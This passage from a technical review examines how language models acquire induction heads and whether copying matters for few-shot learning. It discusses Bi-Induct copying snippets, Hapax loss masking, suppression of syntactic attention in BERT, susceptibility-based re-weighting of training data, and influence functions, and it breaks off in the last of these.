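Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether extra practice at copying during training improves few-shot performance. Their method, Bi-Induct, inserts short artificial sequences into ordinary training text. Each snippet consists of a span of random tokens, a space, and then the same span again, either in the original order or reversed:

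| Direction | Snippet made from A B C D E |
|---|---|
| Forward | A B C D E – A B C D E |
| Backward | A B C D E – E D C B A |

(The dash stands for the space.) An induction head can continue the repeated span in the forward snippet. In the backward snippet, the second D is followed by C, the token that came before D the first time. In a third, balanced version, the direction is random for each snippet. The spans in the main experiments had 20 tokens, so each snippet was 41 tokens long.

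Before each natural example, the program inserts a snippet with probability

m(t) = m₀ · (1 − t/T)

where t is the number of natural tokens seen so far and T is the planned total. Sabry and Belz set m₀ to 0.5, so the probability fell from 50% at the start to 25% halfway through and zero at the end. This adds about one snippet for every four natural examples on average, and three quarters of the snippets come in the first half of training.

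They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile, a large collection of English text, using about 20 tokens per parameter. Models of the same size had the same number of updates and the same sequence length, so they used the same amount of compute. The snippets replaced some of the natural text. The main results are averages over three runs.

Sabry and Belz chose an m₀ of 50% because it produced stronger and more concentrated induction heads, although starting at 25% gave better few-shot performance. In trials with the smallest model and forward snippets, averaged over six runs, starting at 25% gave an average of 31.9 on five benchmarks and a perplexity of 23.9. Starting at 50% gave 30.8 and 26.0, compared with 32.1 and 21.8 for natural text alone. The higher value suits a test of whether stronger heads help, but a lower one might have done less harm.

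### What the extra practice changed

At 1 billion parameters, the results were:

| Training text | 14 benchmarks | 19 function tasks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 24.2 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| With forward snippets | 23.9 | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| With backward snippets | 23.6 | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| With both | 24.3 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

The benchmark averages, measured with three examples per prompt, hardly differ. This is weak evidence that the snippets were harmless, because the models were too small to do well on many of the benchmarks, and a change in few-shot ability could easily go unnoticed when scores are near chance. All four models scored between 49% and 52% on Winogrande, which offers two answers, and 20% or 21% on CommonsenseQA, which offers five.

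The function tasks show a clearer difference. In these tasks, the model sees ten examples and then performs a simple operation, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list. The natural-text model chose the first of three items correctly 69% of the time, compared with 46% to 54% for the others. This task is extractive, meaning the answer is in the list, so the extra practice at copying didn't help even where the model could copy the answer. But at 0.5 billion parameters, the balanced version was slightly ahead of natural text, averaging 10.4 against 9.6.

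The natural-text model's lead at 1 billion parameters doesn't seem to come from learning more from the pairs in the prompt. When Sabry and Belz shuffled the outputs among the examples, its average fell from 20.0 to 17.4, while the average with forward snippets fell from 15.2 to 12.6, so the gap stayed at 4.8 points. Shuffled examples still show what kind of output the task requires, such as capitalised words, and the natural-text model may be better at recognising this.

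The loss of natural text could also explain the lead. All three kinds of snippet raised perplexity and lowered the function-task average by similar amounts, which suggests the direction of copying mattered little. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that displaced text may account for part of the effect. Replacing the snippets with random tokens that don't repeat would separate the effect of losing natural text from any effect of training on copying.

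The snippets strengthened induction in the two smaller model sizes. With the best version for each size, the number of induction-like heads rose from 3 to 5 at 0.13 billion parameters and from 7 to 8 at 0.5 billion. These heads were also two or three layers closer to the input. Sabry and Belz describe them as emerging "earlier", meaning in earlier layers of the finished model. They didn't measure when the heads formed during training.

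At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had higher early peaks in induction score and more induction-like heads than the forward-snippet model (12 compared with 6). It also had better few-shot performance. The evidence that stronger induction heads can form without better few-shot performance therefore comes from the smaller models, where the function-task averages were only about 4% to 10%.

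Training on reversed spans produced almost no heads for backward copying. When the current token is D, such a head could attend to the earlier D, where a previous-token head had stored the information that C came before it. Sabry and Belz therefore measured attention to the earlier copy of the current token. The highest score was about 0.04, and it came from a model trained on forward snippets. This score would miss a model that reversed spans by counting positions. None of their measures tested whether a model could continue a reversed span.

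### Does redundancy hide reliance?

Sabry and Belz distinguish between a mechanism that exists in a model and one that is "load-bearing", meaning that the model needs it to perform as well as it does. A high induction score shows only that the mechanism exists. To test reliance, they ablated the head with the highest induction score in each layer and measured the relative change in the function-task average. At 1 billion parameters the changes were:

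| Training text | Induction heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| With forward snippets | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With backward snippets | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| With both | −8.7% | −4.0% |

The natural-text model lost most at the other two sizes as well. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text produces a few induction heads that the model relies on, while the snippets produce more redundant ones. They suggest that the early snippets recruited several heads that later served as backups for each other.

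But redundancy also makes ablation a poor test of how much a model relies on induction, because the remaining heads can compensate, as they did in Singh and colleagues' small network. Olsson and colleagues had warned that an MLP might normally use two heads but manage reasonably well with one. A smaller drop after ablation shows that a model relies less on the ablated heads, but it may still rely just as much on induction.

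Ablating many more heads can help distinguish these possibilities. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes ablating all the heads identified as induction heads in models that predicted structured sequences of artificial tokens. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. One with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, so either it had another mechanism or some induction heads had been missed. Ablating equal numbers of other heads had little effect.

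In the Bi-Induct experiment, the natural-text model may also have lost more because the ablation removed more of its induction heads. In each of the largest models, the ablation removed one head per layer, 30 of 720 in total, even if a layer's best head did little induction. Sabry and Belz counted 12 of the 30 as induction-like in the natural-text model, compared with 6 in the model with forward snippets. The counts also give little evidence that the snippets left the largest models with more backup heads, though a layer could contain several such heads.

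The ablated heads also do not explain most of the natural-text model's lead. Ablating them lowers its average by 19.5%, from 20.0 to about 16.1, which is still above the averages of the intact models trained with snippets. Better language modelling is the obvious candidate to explain the rest.

Distinguishing redundancy from lack of reliance would require ablating more heads until a model could no longer copy random sequences, then measuring its few-shot performance. If performance barely changed, the model wouldn't need induction for those tasks. Without such a test, the experiment supports only the conclusion that replacing some natural text with copying practice didn't reliably improve few-shot performance in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

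### Other ways to shorten the plateau

Changing the training objective can also encourage induction. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at each position instead of one. To test induction, they trained small models on children's stories and replaced the characters' names in 100 test stories with random two-token names. Once a name has appeared, a model can predict the name's second token by inductive copying when the first token recurs.

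Small models trained to predict two tokens learned induction much better than ordinary models, some of which learned practically none. The advantage disappeared at about 100 million parameters. Gloeckle and colleagues reported each model's best result over up to 90 passes through the data, so the comparison shows how well the models learned induction but not how early they learned it.

The paper offers this experiment as part of its explanation for why multi-token prediction improves language models, but better induction is unlikely to be the main cause of the improvement on programming problems. Among models from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, multi-token prediction made the small ones worse at these problems and helped only the larger ones. The benefit appeared at sizes where the induction advantage had already disappeared.

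Training on more varied tasks is another option. Sabry and Belz report that Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau*, found that models trained on several in-context learning tasks in parallel left the plateau sooner than models trained on one. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that copying emerged more easily when the data also allowed a second strategy. Both results come from artificial tasks. Ordinary text already mixes many kinds of prediction, so adding variety might help a language model less.

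## Removing the training signal for copying

Sabry and Belz gave their models extra training on copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, instead removed the training signal for copying. They tested whether a language model that copies poorly would still learn abstractive few-shot tasks, such as naming a country's capital after five examples. The October 2026 revision of their study, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, includes a larger model and a control with random masking.

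### Suppressing the heads directly

Şahin and colleagues first tried to act on the heads themselves. They added the average prefix-matching score of all heads to the training loss, multiplied by a constant λ:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · (average prefix-matching score)

Prefix matching then raises the total loss unless it improves prediction by more than the penalty.

In one version, the researchers computed the score on random sequences fed to the model alongside the ordinary text. The model learned to keep the score low on those sequences but still matched and copied in natural text. In the other version, they computed the score on the training text. This lowered the score on both natural text and random sequences, but the model still learned to copy random sequences.

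In the text A B C … A, an induction head attends to B. The attention patterns showed that the penalised model instead attended one position further on, to C, which the penalty didn't cover, and still predicted B. This is possible because information about a token doesn't stay only at that token's position. For example, a previous-token head writes "preceded by B" at the position of C.

A model with a low prefix-matching score may therefore still be able to copy. Similarly, Godey and Artzi's models with few induction heads did not necessarily copy poorly.

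Şahin and colleagues also tried resetting heads in a model with 160 million parameters, giving new random weights to any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. The model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as one trained without resets. When they also reset the optimiser's records for those heads, training stalled and every head's score rose. Training kept producing copying as long as it lowered the loss, so the researchers decided to change which behaviours lowered the loss.

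### A precedent from grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) had earlier suppressed a structure unrelated to copying during training, to see what depended on it. The model was BERT, which fills in missing words from the text on both sides. Early in training, some of BERT's heads abruptly begin to attend to grammatical neighbours, for example from a verb to its object, and the loss drops steeply at the same time. Soon afterwards the model improves on BLiMP, a test of whether it can tell which of two sentences is grammatical.

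This closely resembles the phase change of induction heads and raises the same question of whether the heads improve the model's performance. Earlier researchers had found that removing such heads from a trained model did more damage than removing others. But across 25 BERT models trained with different random seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of the structure and performance on BLiMP, so the heads might have been a by-product of training.

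Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatically linked words, or rewarded it if λ was negative:

loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ (strongest attention by any head between two linked words)

The sum runs over all linked pairs in the text. After 100,000 steps, the averages of three runs were:

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
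|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

They conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. The BLiMP average doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since guessing scores 0.5 and the penalised model kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. They acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities.

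They also found that, with the penalty in place, the loss had a different abrupt drop at about step 6,000, well before the usual one at 20,000 to 30,000. The model seemed to have learned a competing strategy that relied more on distant words. A brief penalty let the model start learning this strategy earlier and slightly improved the final model, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. If the penalty lasted well past the competing strategy's onset, the grammatical structure never formed abruptly. An improvement after suppressing a structure can therefore come from what the model learns instead, so it doesn't show that the structure was useless.

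### Leaving copyable tokens out of the loss

Şahin and colleagues called their final method Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It is a form of loss masking in which a token doesn't count towards the loss if it completes a bigram that has already occurred in the same context:

mask position j if, for some earlier i, x_(i−1) = x_(j−1) and x_i = x_j

The loss is the average over the remaining positions. Take the text "The cat sat. The cat sat.", with each full stop as a token of its own:

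| Position | Token | Bigram it completes | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | none | yes |
| 2 | cat | The cat | yes |
| 3 | sat | cat sat | yes |
| 4 | . | sat . | yes |
| 5 | The | . The | yes |
| 6 | cat | The cat (again) | no |
| 7 | sat | cat sat (again) | no |
| 8 | . | sat . (again) | no |

The rule masks 3 of the 8 tokens. The second "The" still counts because "The" had not followed any earlier full stop, so an induction head couldn't have predicted it.

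(The example treats both occurrences of "The" as the same token. Many tokenizers distinguish a word with a space before it from the same word without one, and the rule would then miss the second "The cat".)

The mask removes the reward for copying and also makes inductive copying give the wrong answer wherever loss remains. Suppose a position contributes to the loss and the token just before it has already occurred in the context. Whatever followed that token earlier can't be the right answer now, because the bigram would then be a repeat and the mask would have removed the position. In terms of the measures that Aoyama and colleagues defined, the reliability of repeated tokens is zero at the positions that contribute to the loss.

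The gradient shows the consequence. If the model gives token k the probability p_k, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit of k is

p_k − 1 if k is the right answer, and p_k if it is not

At these positions, the token that an induction head would promote is never the correct next token. The loss gradient with respect to that token's logit is therefore always positive, so gradient descent always pushes the logit down. As a result, Hapax trains the model against copying in addition to removing the training signal for it.

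Removing the training signal for copying also affects common phrases that a model can predict without copying. After "of the" has occurred in a text, every later "of" that counts toward the loss is followed by something other than "the". Training therefore pushes the model to give "the" a low probability there, although even a one-layer model without induction heads would predict it from general word-pair statistics. This makes a Hapax model different from an ordinary model that merely lacks induction heads.

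Masking is the extreme case of giving some tokens less weight. Wang and Murfet used less extreme re-weighting to speed up, delay or prevent induction in a model with 3 million parameters. Şahin and colleagues wanted to see what else a much larger model would learn.

### How far copying fell

The main experiment compares two models, each with one billion parameters and 128 attention heads, one trained with Hapax and the other in the ordinary way. Both used the architecture, settings and training text of Pythia. Training lasted about 20,000 steps, or roughly 40 billion tokens, and the mask removed 31.7% of these tokens from the Hapax model's loss.

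To test copying, Şahin and colleagues showed the models 25 random tokens, then repeated the first 24 and asked for the 25th. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, in relative terms. It also did worse on 23 of the 24 extractive tasks on which the two models differed significantly. On the task of picking the first of three listed words, the ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time and the Hapax model 19.1%, below the one in three expected from picking a listed word at random.

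That last result is surprising, because the mask doesn't cover this kind of copying. In the prompt "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the answer is "pen". The earlier colon was followed by "foil", so "pen" would complete a new bigram and count towards the loss. Reusing a single word in a new place therefore still reduced the loss during training. Either this ability shares components with inductive copying, or the pressure against repeating bigrams made the model less likely to repeat words in general.

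The model might also have copied badly simply because it had fewer tokens to learn from. Şahin and colleagues tested this by masking the same number of positions in each context at random. At step 5,000, the results were:

| Masking | Copying accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Hapax | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The ordinary model's loss at this point was 2.67, so randomly removing almost a third of the training signal did little harm. The effect of masking depends on which tokens the mask removes. However, the random-masking run ended at step 5,000, so it doesn't show how a randomly masked model would have done on abstractive tasks at the end of training.

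Copying also persisted under Hapax, since a 66% relative drop leaves about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy. If the ordinary model ended up copying about as well as the randomly masked one, the Hapax model's accuracy must have risen from 13% at step 5,000 to roughly 30% by the end of training. Copying seems to have grown slowly even though the loss discouraged it.

Near-identical tokens may have contributed, since the mask covers only exact repeats. "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, but their vectors in the ordinary model have a cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 would mean the same direction). A model can get some training in copying from such pairs. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a stricter variant, Thresholded-Hapax, which also masks a position if both tokens of its bigram have a similarity above 0.3 to the tokens of an earlier bigram. This removed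 52.5% of tokens from the loss and lowered copying accuracy by 89%.

The Hapax model is much worse than the ordinary model at predicting ordinary text. At step 5,000 its loss was 1.09 nats higher, which means it gave the right token only a third as much probability, on a geometric average. If the two models did equally well on the unmasked tokens, the whole gap would come from the 31.7% that were masked. The loss on those tokens would be about 3.4 nats higher on average, so their probability would be about 30 times lower.

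For comparison, the phase change in Olsson and colleagues' models raised the token-loss difference by only about 0.25 nats. The two quantities aren't the same, but missing induction heads alone can't easily explain a gap this large. The gap is consistent with the model having learned to avoid repeats.

Avoiding repetition helped the Hapax model in free writing. GPT-4o-mini rated 100 continuations by each model and judged 84% of the ordinary model's not fluent. In Şahin and colleagues' examples, the ordinary model soon starts repeating itself, while the Hapax model continues the story.

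### Abstractive tasks without the phase change

The researchers then tested 34 abstractive tasks with five examples per prompt. They scored each task in two ways. In the normal setting, the right answer to the new question could also be the answer to one of the examples, which is likely when a task has few possible answers. In the other setting, they chose examples with different answers, so that the model could never succeed by repeating one. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

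| Tasks | Ordinary, normal setting | Hapax, normal setting | Ordinary, answer kept out | Hapax, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Word translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying sentences and passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
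| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

In the normal setting, the Hapax model did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the difference was significant. With the answer kept out, it did better on 26 of 28. These results suggest that abstractive few-shot learning doesn't depend on inductive copying, because losing most of the copying should otherwise have lowered accuracy on nearly all the tasks.

The most convincing evidence comes from tasks where almost every question has a different answer, because repeating an earlier answer rarely helps there. The Hapax model named 42.3% of capitals correctly, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary model, and formed 78.2% of past tenses correctly, compared with 55.3%. These scores hardly changed between the two settings. Part of the Hapax model's lead may still come from wrongly repeating earlier answers less often, so it needn't mean that the model understood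 the tasks better.

The three classification tasks ask for the topic of a news item, the sentiment of a sentence, or the answer to a multiple-choice question. In the normal setting, the Hapax model did far worse on them than the ordinary model, averaging 9.4% against 39.2%. These tasks have only a few labels, which usually appear in the examples, so a model can score fairly well by repeating them. The ordinary model's average fell to 4.7% when the right label was missing from the examples, which suggests that much of its success came from copying labels.

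The Hapax model's better result when the answer is kept out of the examples isn't clear evidence of skill either, because a model can do well in that setting by avoiding repetition. Sentiment has two labels, so if the right one is "positive", all five examples must be labelled "negative", and a model that avoids the label it has seen will be right. Şahin and colleagues also trained a Hapax model with 2.8 billion parameters. It scored 86.7% on sentiment with the answer kept out, but 28.8% in the normal setting, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

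The same effect appears in multiple choice. On CommonsenseQA, where the answer is one of five letters, the larger Hapax model went from 17.0% in the normal setting to 44.3% when the correct letter was kept out of the examples. If all letters are equally common, the five examples use about three of the four wrong letters on average, and a model that ignored the question and guessed among the unused letters would be right about 59% of the time. The Hapax model could therefore have reached 44.3% without knowing any of the answers.

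The normal setting favours a model that repeats labels, while the setting with the answer missing favours one that avoids them. The Hapax model's overall average rose from 19.5% to 22.1% when the answer was missing, which wouldn't happen if it merely ignored earlier labels. Its seven-point lead in that setting therefore overstates its ability. In the normal setting, without the three classification tasks, it averaged about 20.4%, against 18.8% for the ordinary model. This is good evidence that abstractive few-shot learning survived, but weak evidence that it improved.

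In two additional runs with different random starts, accuracy with the answer kept out stayed below 3% until step 3,000 in both the ordinary models and those with the phase change suppressed, then rose in both at the same time. The ordinary models had already gone through their phase change, with the token-loss difference peaking at step 1,600. Suppressing the phase change didn't delay abstractive learning, so the fact that models usually learn copying before abstractive tasks doesn't mean that learning to copy prepares them for those tasks.

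These additional runs show the same pattern, but they used different hardware and a different number format from the main run, so only one seed used the standard configuration. The larger models, trained on 52 billion tokens, show it too. In the normal setting, Hapax averaged 25.2% and ordinary training 23.0%, although Hapax again scored lower on the classification tasks (23.2% against 41.2%).

Low accuracy is a bigger limitation. Both one-billion-parameter models answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly. On antonyms, the ordinary model scored 0.7% and the Hapax model 2.2%, and scores this low are weak evidence about what an ability depends on. More examples still helped on most tasks, so the models were learning something from the prompt. Training also stopped at about a seventh of Pythia's usual length, soon after the point where Yin and Steinhardt saw function-vector heads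 begin to strengthen, so the results can't rule out a dependence on induction heads that appears later.

The stricter variant is harder to interpret. It averaged less than the ordinary model both in the normal setting (10.9%) and with the answer kept out (12.8%). Yet it named 29.1% of capitals, about as many as the ordinary model, and did best of the three at translation, at 7.9%. Şahin and colleagues suggest that the similarity threshold removes many pairs within a language, while pairs across languages usually fall below it and keep contributing to training. The general decline could come from losing copying or from losing half the training signal. The random-masking control can't distinguish these explanations because it masked only 31.7%.

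### Why translation can survive

Translation doesn't suffer partly because it seems to rely on other heads. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy the meaning of whole words instead of single tokens. Models use these concept-level heads for tasks such as translating words, but need ordinary induction heads to copy nonsense. With the ordinary induction heads ablated, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. The Hapax model developed concept-level heads to about the same degree as the ordinary model, and function-vector heads too.

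The mask also leaves much of the relevant training data untouched. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) examines phrases in the same text that follow a similar template, such as a list of countries with their capitals. Removing these structures from the training data lowered few-shot accuracy by a relative 51.1%, compared with 1.5% for removing random tokens. The structures also mattered more than exact repetition. Each line of such a list puts new words into the same template, so Hapax masks only the few bigrams that recur, and the capitals still count towards the loss.

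### What the token-loss difference was measuring

In the two additional runs, the Hapax models learned abstractive tasks at the same pace as the ordinary models, even though their in-context learning seemed to collapse when measured by loss. The ordinary models' token-loss difference rose to 0.45 nats and then settled at 0.42. The Hapax models' difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning that they predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th.

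The contradiction disappears if one separates the tokens that copying can predict from the rest. Let c(t) be the share of texts in which the token at position t completes a repeated bigram. Then

L(t) = (1 − c(t)) · L_new(t) + c(t) · L_repeat(t)

where L_new and L_repeat are the average losses on the two kinds of token. The share c(t) grows along a text, because there is more and more to repeat.

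Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that 10% of tokens are repeats at position 50 and 25% at position 500. On new bigrams, let both models have a loss of 3.5 at position 50 and 3.3 at position 500, so they gain equally from context. On repeats, let the ordinary model's loss be 1.5 and the Hapax model's 5.0 at both positions. Then:

| Model | L(50) | L(500) | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
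| Ordinary | 3.30 | 2.85 | 0.45 |
| Hapax | 3.65 | 3.73 | −0.08 |
| Either, new bigrams only | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.20 |

More than half of the ordinary model's token-loss difference comes from repeats becoming more common. The same trend makes the Hapax model appear to get worse with context when it actually improves.

Şahin and colleagues made this separation on real text by keeping only samples in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token completed a repeated bigram. On these samples, the token-loss difference rose gradually in both models, with no phase change and no significant difference between them. An earlier version of the paper reported a slight lead for Hapax. The abrupt rise that Olsson and colleagues observed in 2022 therefore seems to come mostly from copying exact repeats. The measure gives much less support to their proposal that induction heads matter for in-context learning beyond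 literal copying.

But the filtered measure is also biased, because it selects positions by the token that actually comes next and keeps exactly those where copying fails. When an ordinary model forms induction heads, it starts to copy wrongly at these positions, for example by predicting "Dursley" after "Mrs" when the text has "Potter". These mistakes raise the loss, probably more at the 500th token, where there is more to copy from. If induction heads also helped with some new bigrams, the increase in loss could hide that benefit. A smooth curve therefore doesn't prove that the heads contribute nothing beyond exact copying.

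### The parts of the circuit that remain

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point. Their scores rose sharply early in training and later declined. In the Hapax model, only one head passed 0.8, and the scores rose gradually over 1,800 steps. In the additional runs, 8 and 9 heads passed 0.8 with ordinary training, compared with 1 and 2 with Hapax.

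Many of the heads that still matched under Hapax didn't copy. Şahin and colleagues ablated the ten highest-scoring heads in each model one at a time. This showed that six of the ten heads in the Hapax model lowered the probability of the right token, compared with two in the ordinary model.

Some prefix matching survives even when the loss no longer rewards copying. Şahin and colleagues suggest that this happens because models need previous-token heads for other purposes, such as reassembling words that the tokenizer has split. Once information about the previous token is in the residual stream, some later heads may match on it because of their random starting weights.

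They tested this with two snapshots of the ordinary model, one from before training and one from step 5,000. At step 5,000, layer 4 contained a previous-token head, but no head up to that layer was strong at prefix matching. When they inserted this layer's output into the untrained model, the highest prefix-matching score among the random heads in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that then scored highest were also among the top five in the fully trained ordinary model. The Hapax model had started from the same weights, and two of its top three heads at the end of training also responded.

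So some heads are biased towards prefix matching before any training, once they have something to match on. But 0.122 is far below 0.8, and random weights alone can't explain the strongest head in the Hapax model.

The mask may explain the rest. At positions that count toward the loss, the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token is always wrong, so a model can improve by finding that token and lowering its probability. This requires a previous-token head and prefix matching, then the reverse of copying, and the six suppressing heads behave this way. If they arose for this reason, Hapax still rewards two of the three subcircuits that Singh and colleagues identified, layer 1 and matching, and reverses only copying. The experiment would then show that abstractive few-shot learning is possible without most copying and without the phase change, but not whether it needs the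 earlier parts of the circuit.

Ablating the two strongest previous-token heads in the fully trained ordinary model brought its accuracy close to zero. The Hapax model lost less accuracy, and the stricter variant lost even less. Şahin and colleagues attribute these smaller losses to strategies spread over more components. This evidence is partial because the ablations tested only fully trained models, all of which had previous-token heads available throughout training.

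## Re-weighting and deleting training examples

Şahin and colleagues used a fixed rule about repeated bigrams to decide which tokens to mask. Two methods published in January 2026 instead measure how training data affects particular attention heads, and researchers use the results to change the data. One method re-weights single tokens, while the other deletes or duplicates stretches of text. Both could speed up or hold back induction head formation. The study that deleted and duplicated text also reports that in-context learning, measured by loss, rose and fell with induction head formation.

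### How a head responds to a small shift in the data

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) wanted to find training data that would produce a desired internal structure. They first needed to know how each attention head responds when one token counts for slightly more in the training data. They call this response a susceptibility, after the measure in physics of how a material's magnetisation changes in a magnetic field. *Structural Inference* (2025), by Baker, Wang and colleagues, introduced susceptibilities for small language models.

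To estimate a susceptibility, the researchers take a trained model with weights w* and freeze everything except one head. They let that head's weights wander at random near their trained values, with a pull towards values that give a low loss. Each setting w along the way has an excess loss:

φ(w) = L(w) − L(w*)

Here L is the average loss over the training text. If ℓ is the loss on one particular token in its context, the head's susceptibility to that token is

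χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

with the covariance taken over all the sampled settings. Suppose that disturbing the head raises the loss on this token by more than it raises the average loss. The covariance is then positive and χ is negative. Giving the token more weight would make such disturbances more costly, so the head's weights would stray less and its average excess loss would fall. A positive χ means the opposite.

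The covariance predicts the effect of a change in the data without retraining. But the prediction holds only for very small changes, and it describes weights close to those the model has already reached. It doesn't directly predict what a model trained from scratch on different data will learn.

### Working back from the heads to the data

With many heads and many tokens, the susceptibilities form a matrix χ with one row per head and one column per token. Let dh list small changes in how much each token counts, and let dμ list the resulting changes in the heads' average excess losses. Apart from a constant factor,

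dμ = χ dh

Wang and Murfet reverse this relation. They choose the change they want in the heads and solve for the change in the data:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

The matrix χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. Because there are far more tokens than heads, many different changes in the data would have the same effect on the heads. The pseudoinverse gives the smallest of these changes.

A singular value decomposition shows how this works. It splits χ into independent modes:

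χ = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links a pattern v in the data to a pattern u across the heads. Changing the data by one unit along v moves the heads by σ units along u, so moving the heads by one unit requires changing the data by 1/σ units.

Take two heads and two kinds of token, with these invented susceptibilities:

| | Repeated bigrams | Word endings |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 3 | 1 |
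| Other head | 1 | 3 |

If both kinds of token gain one unit of weight, both heads move by 4. If repeated bigrams gain one unit and word endings lose one, the induction head moves by 2 and the other head by −2. These are the two modes, with σ₁ = 4 and σ₂ = 2.

Now suppose that the induction head should move by 1 and the other head should stay where it is. This target, (1, 0), is the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which lie along the two modes. Dividing each part by its σ gives the change in the data:

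dh = (0.5, 0.5)/4 + (0.5, −0.5)/2 = (0.375, −0.125)

The weight on repeated bigrams rises by 0.375 and the weight on word endings falls by 0.125. This moves the induction head by 3 × 0.375 − 0.125 = 1 and the other head by 0.375 − 3 × 0.125 = 0. Without the cut to word endings, the other head would have moved by 0.375.

The rule becomes impractical when two heads respond almost alike. If the table contained 2.9 in place of each 1, σ₂ would be only 0.1. The same target would then require changes of about 5.1 and −4.9, which are far too large for a theory that assumes small shifts. If the heads responded identically, σ₂ would be zero and no re-weighting could move them apart.

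The equations also don't identify which mode concerns induction. They control an average excess loss, which doesn't measure copying. Earlier work by Baker, Wang and colleagues had linked the second-strongest mode to the induction circuit by examining which heads and tokens it involved. This mode contrasts repeated bigrams with word endings in the data, and the induction circuit with the remaining heads in the model.

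### Weights of 0, 1, 2 and 4

Wang and Murfet tested the method on an attention-only model with 3 million parameters, two layers and eight heads per layer. They measured the susceptibility of all 16 heads to each token in a large sample of the training text, then reduced each token's 16 values to a single score along the second mode. Tokens that complete repeated bigrams tend to have strongly negative scores. In an abstract about the enzyme phospholipase, for example, the pieces of rare biological terms scored strongly negative only from their second appearance onward.

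The researchers took only the direction of the change from the theory and chose its size themselves. Tokens with a score below −2 received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the training loss, depending on the run. Tokens with a score above 0 kept a weight of 1, and the weight changed linearly in between. A token with a score of −1 therefore had a weight of 0.5 when the lowest-scoring tokens had a weight of 0, and 2.5 when they had a weight of 4.

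For each setting, they trained four models from different random starts. To save computing time, they measured susceptibilities for only about 4,000 steps' worth of training text and trained on that text several times over, for up to about 20,000 steps. The induction circuit normally forms well before that.

With a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed, and the previous-token heads were also weaker. With weights of 2 and 4, induction heads formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models with the ordinary weight of 1 typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. The results agreed across four random starts, which makes them better evidence than a single pair of runs would be.

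The intervention weakened previous-token heads, so it affected more than the last step of copying. This fits Singh and colleagues' view that subcircuits depend on one another for their training signal. But zero weighting also changed how the model responded to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets, so the previous-token heads may have lost other uses too. Giving examples extra weight had fewer side effects.

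The experiment doesn't show that susceptibilities are necessary for finding the right tokens. A simple search for repeated bigrams would pick out many of them, but the four settings include neither such a search nor a random mask for comparison. Şahin and colleagues' control does make it unlikely that the number of masked tokens alone explains the result.

A second experiment by Wang and Murfet gives a reason to doubt the theory's predictions for large changes. They trained small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training data fitted both a nesting rule (the parentheses nest correctly) and a counting rule (there are equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses). To favour nesting, they added strings meant to make the counting rule more complex to represent. More models learned nesting, and the average score on test strings that only the nesting rule classifies correctly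 rose from 0.31 to 0.50. But the added strings lowered the measured complexity of both solutions, and lowered nesting's more than counting's. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes may have been too large for the linear approximation.

Measuring susceptibilities also takes a lot of compute. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the measurement to Pythia-14M, with 780,000 susceptibility vectors, but Wang and Murfet's attempt to control induction heads this way used models of at most 3 million parameters.

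### The influence of a sample on one head

Jianhui Chen, Yuzhang Luo and Liangming Pan chose their data with influence functions, an older statistical tool, in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. An influence function estimates how some property f of a trained model would change if one training sample z counted for slightly more:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on the sample changes with the weights, and ∇f does the same for the property. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures the curvature of that loss.

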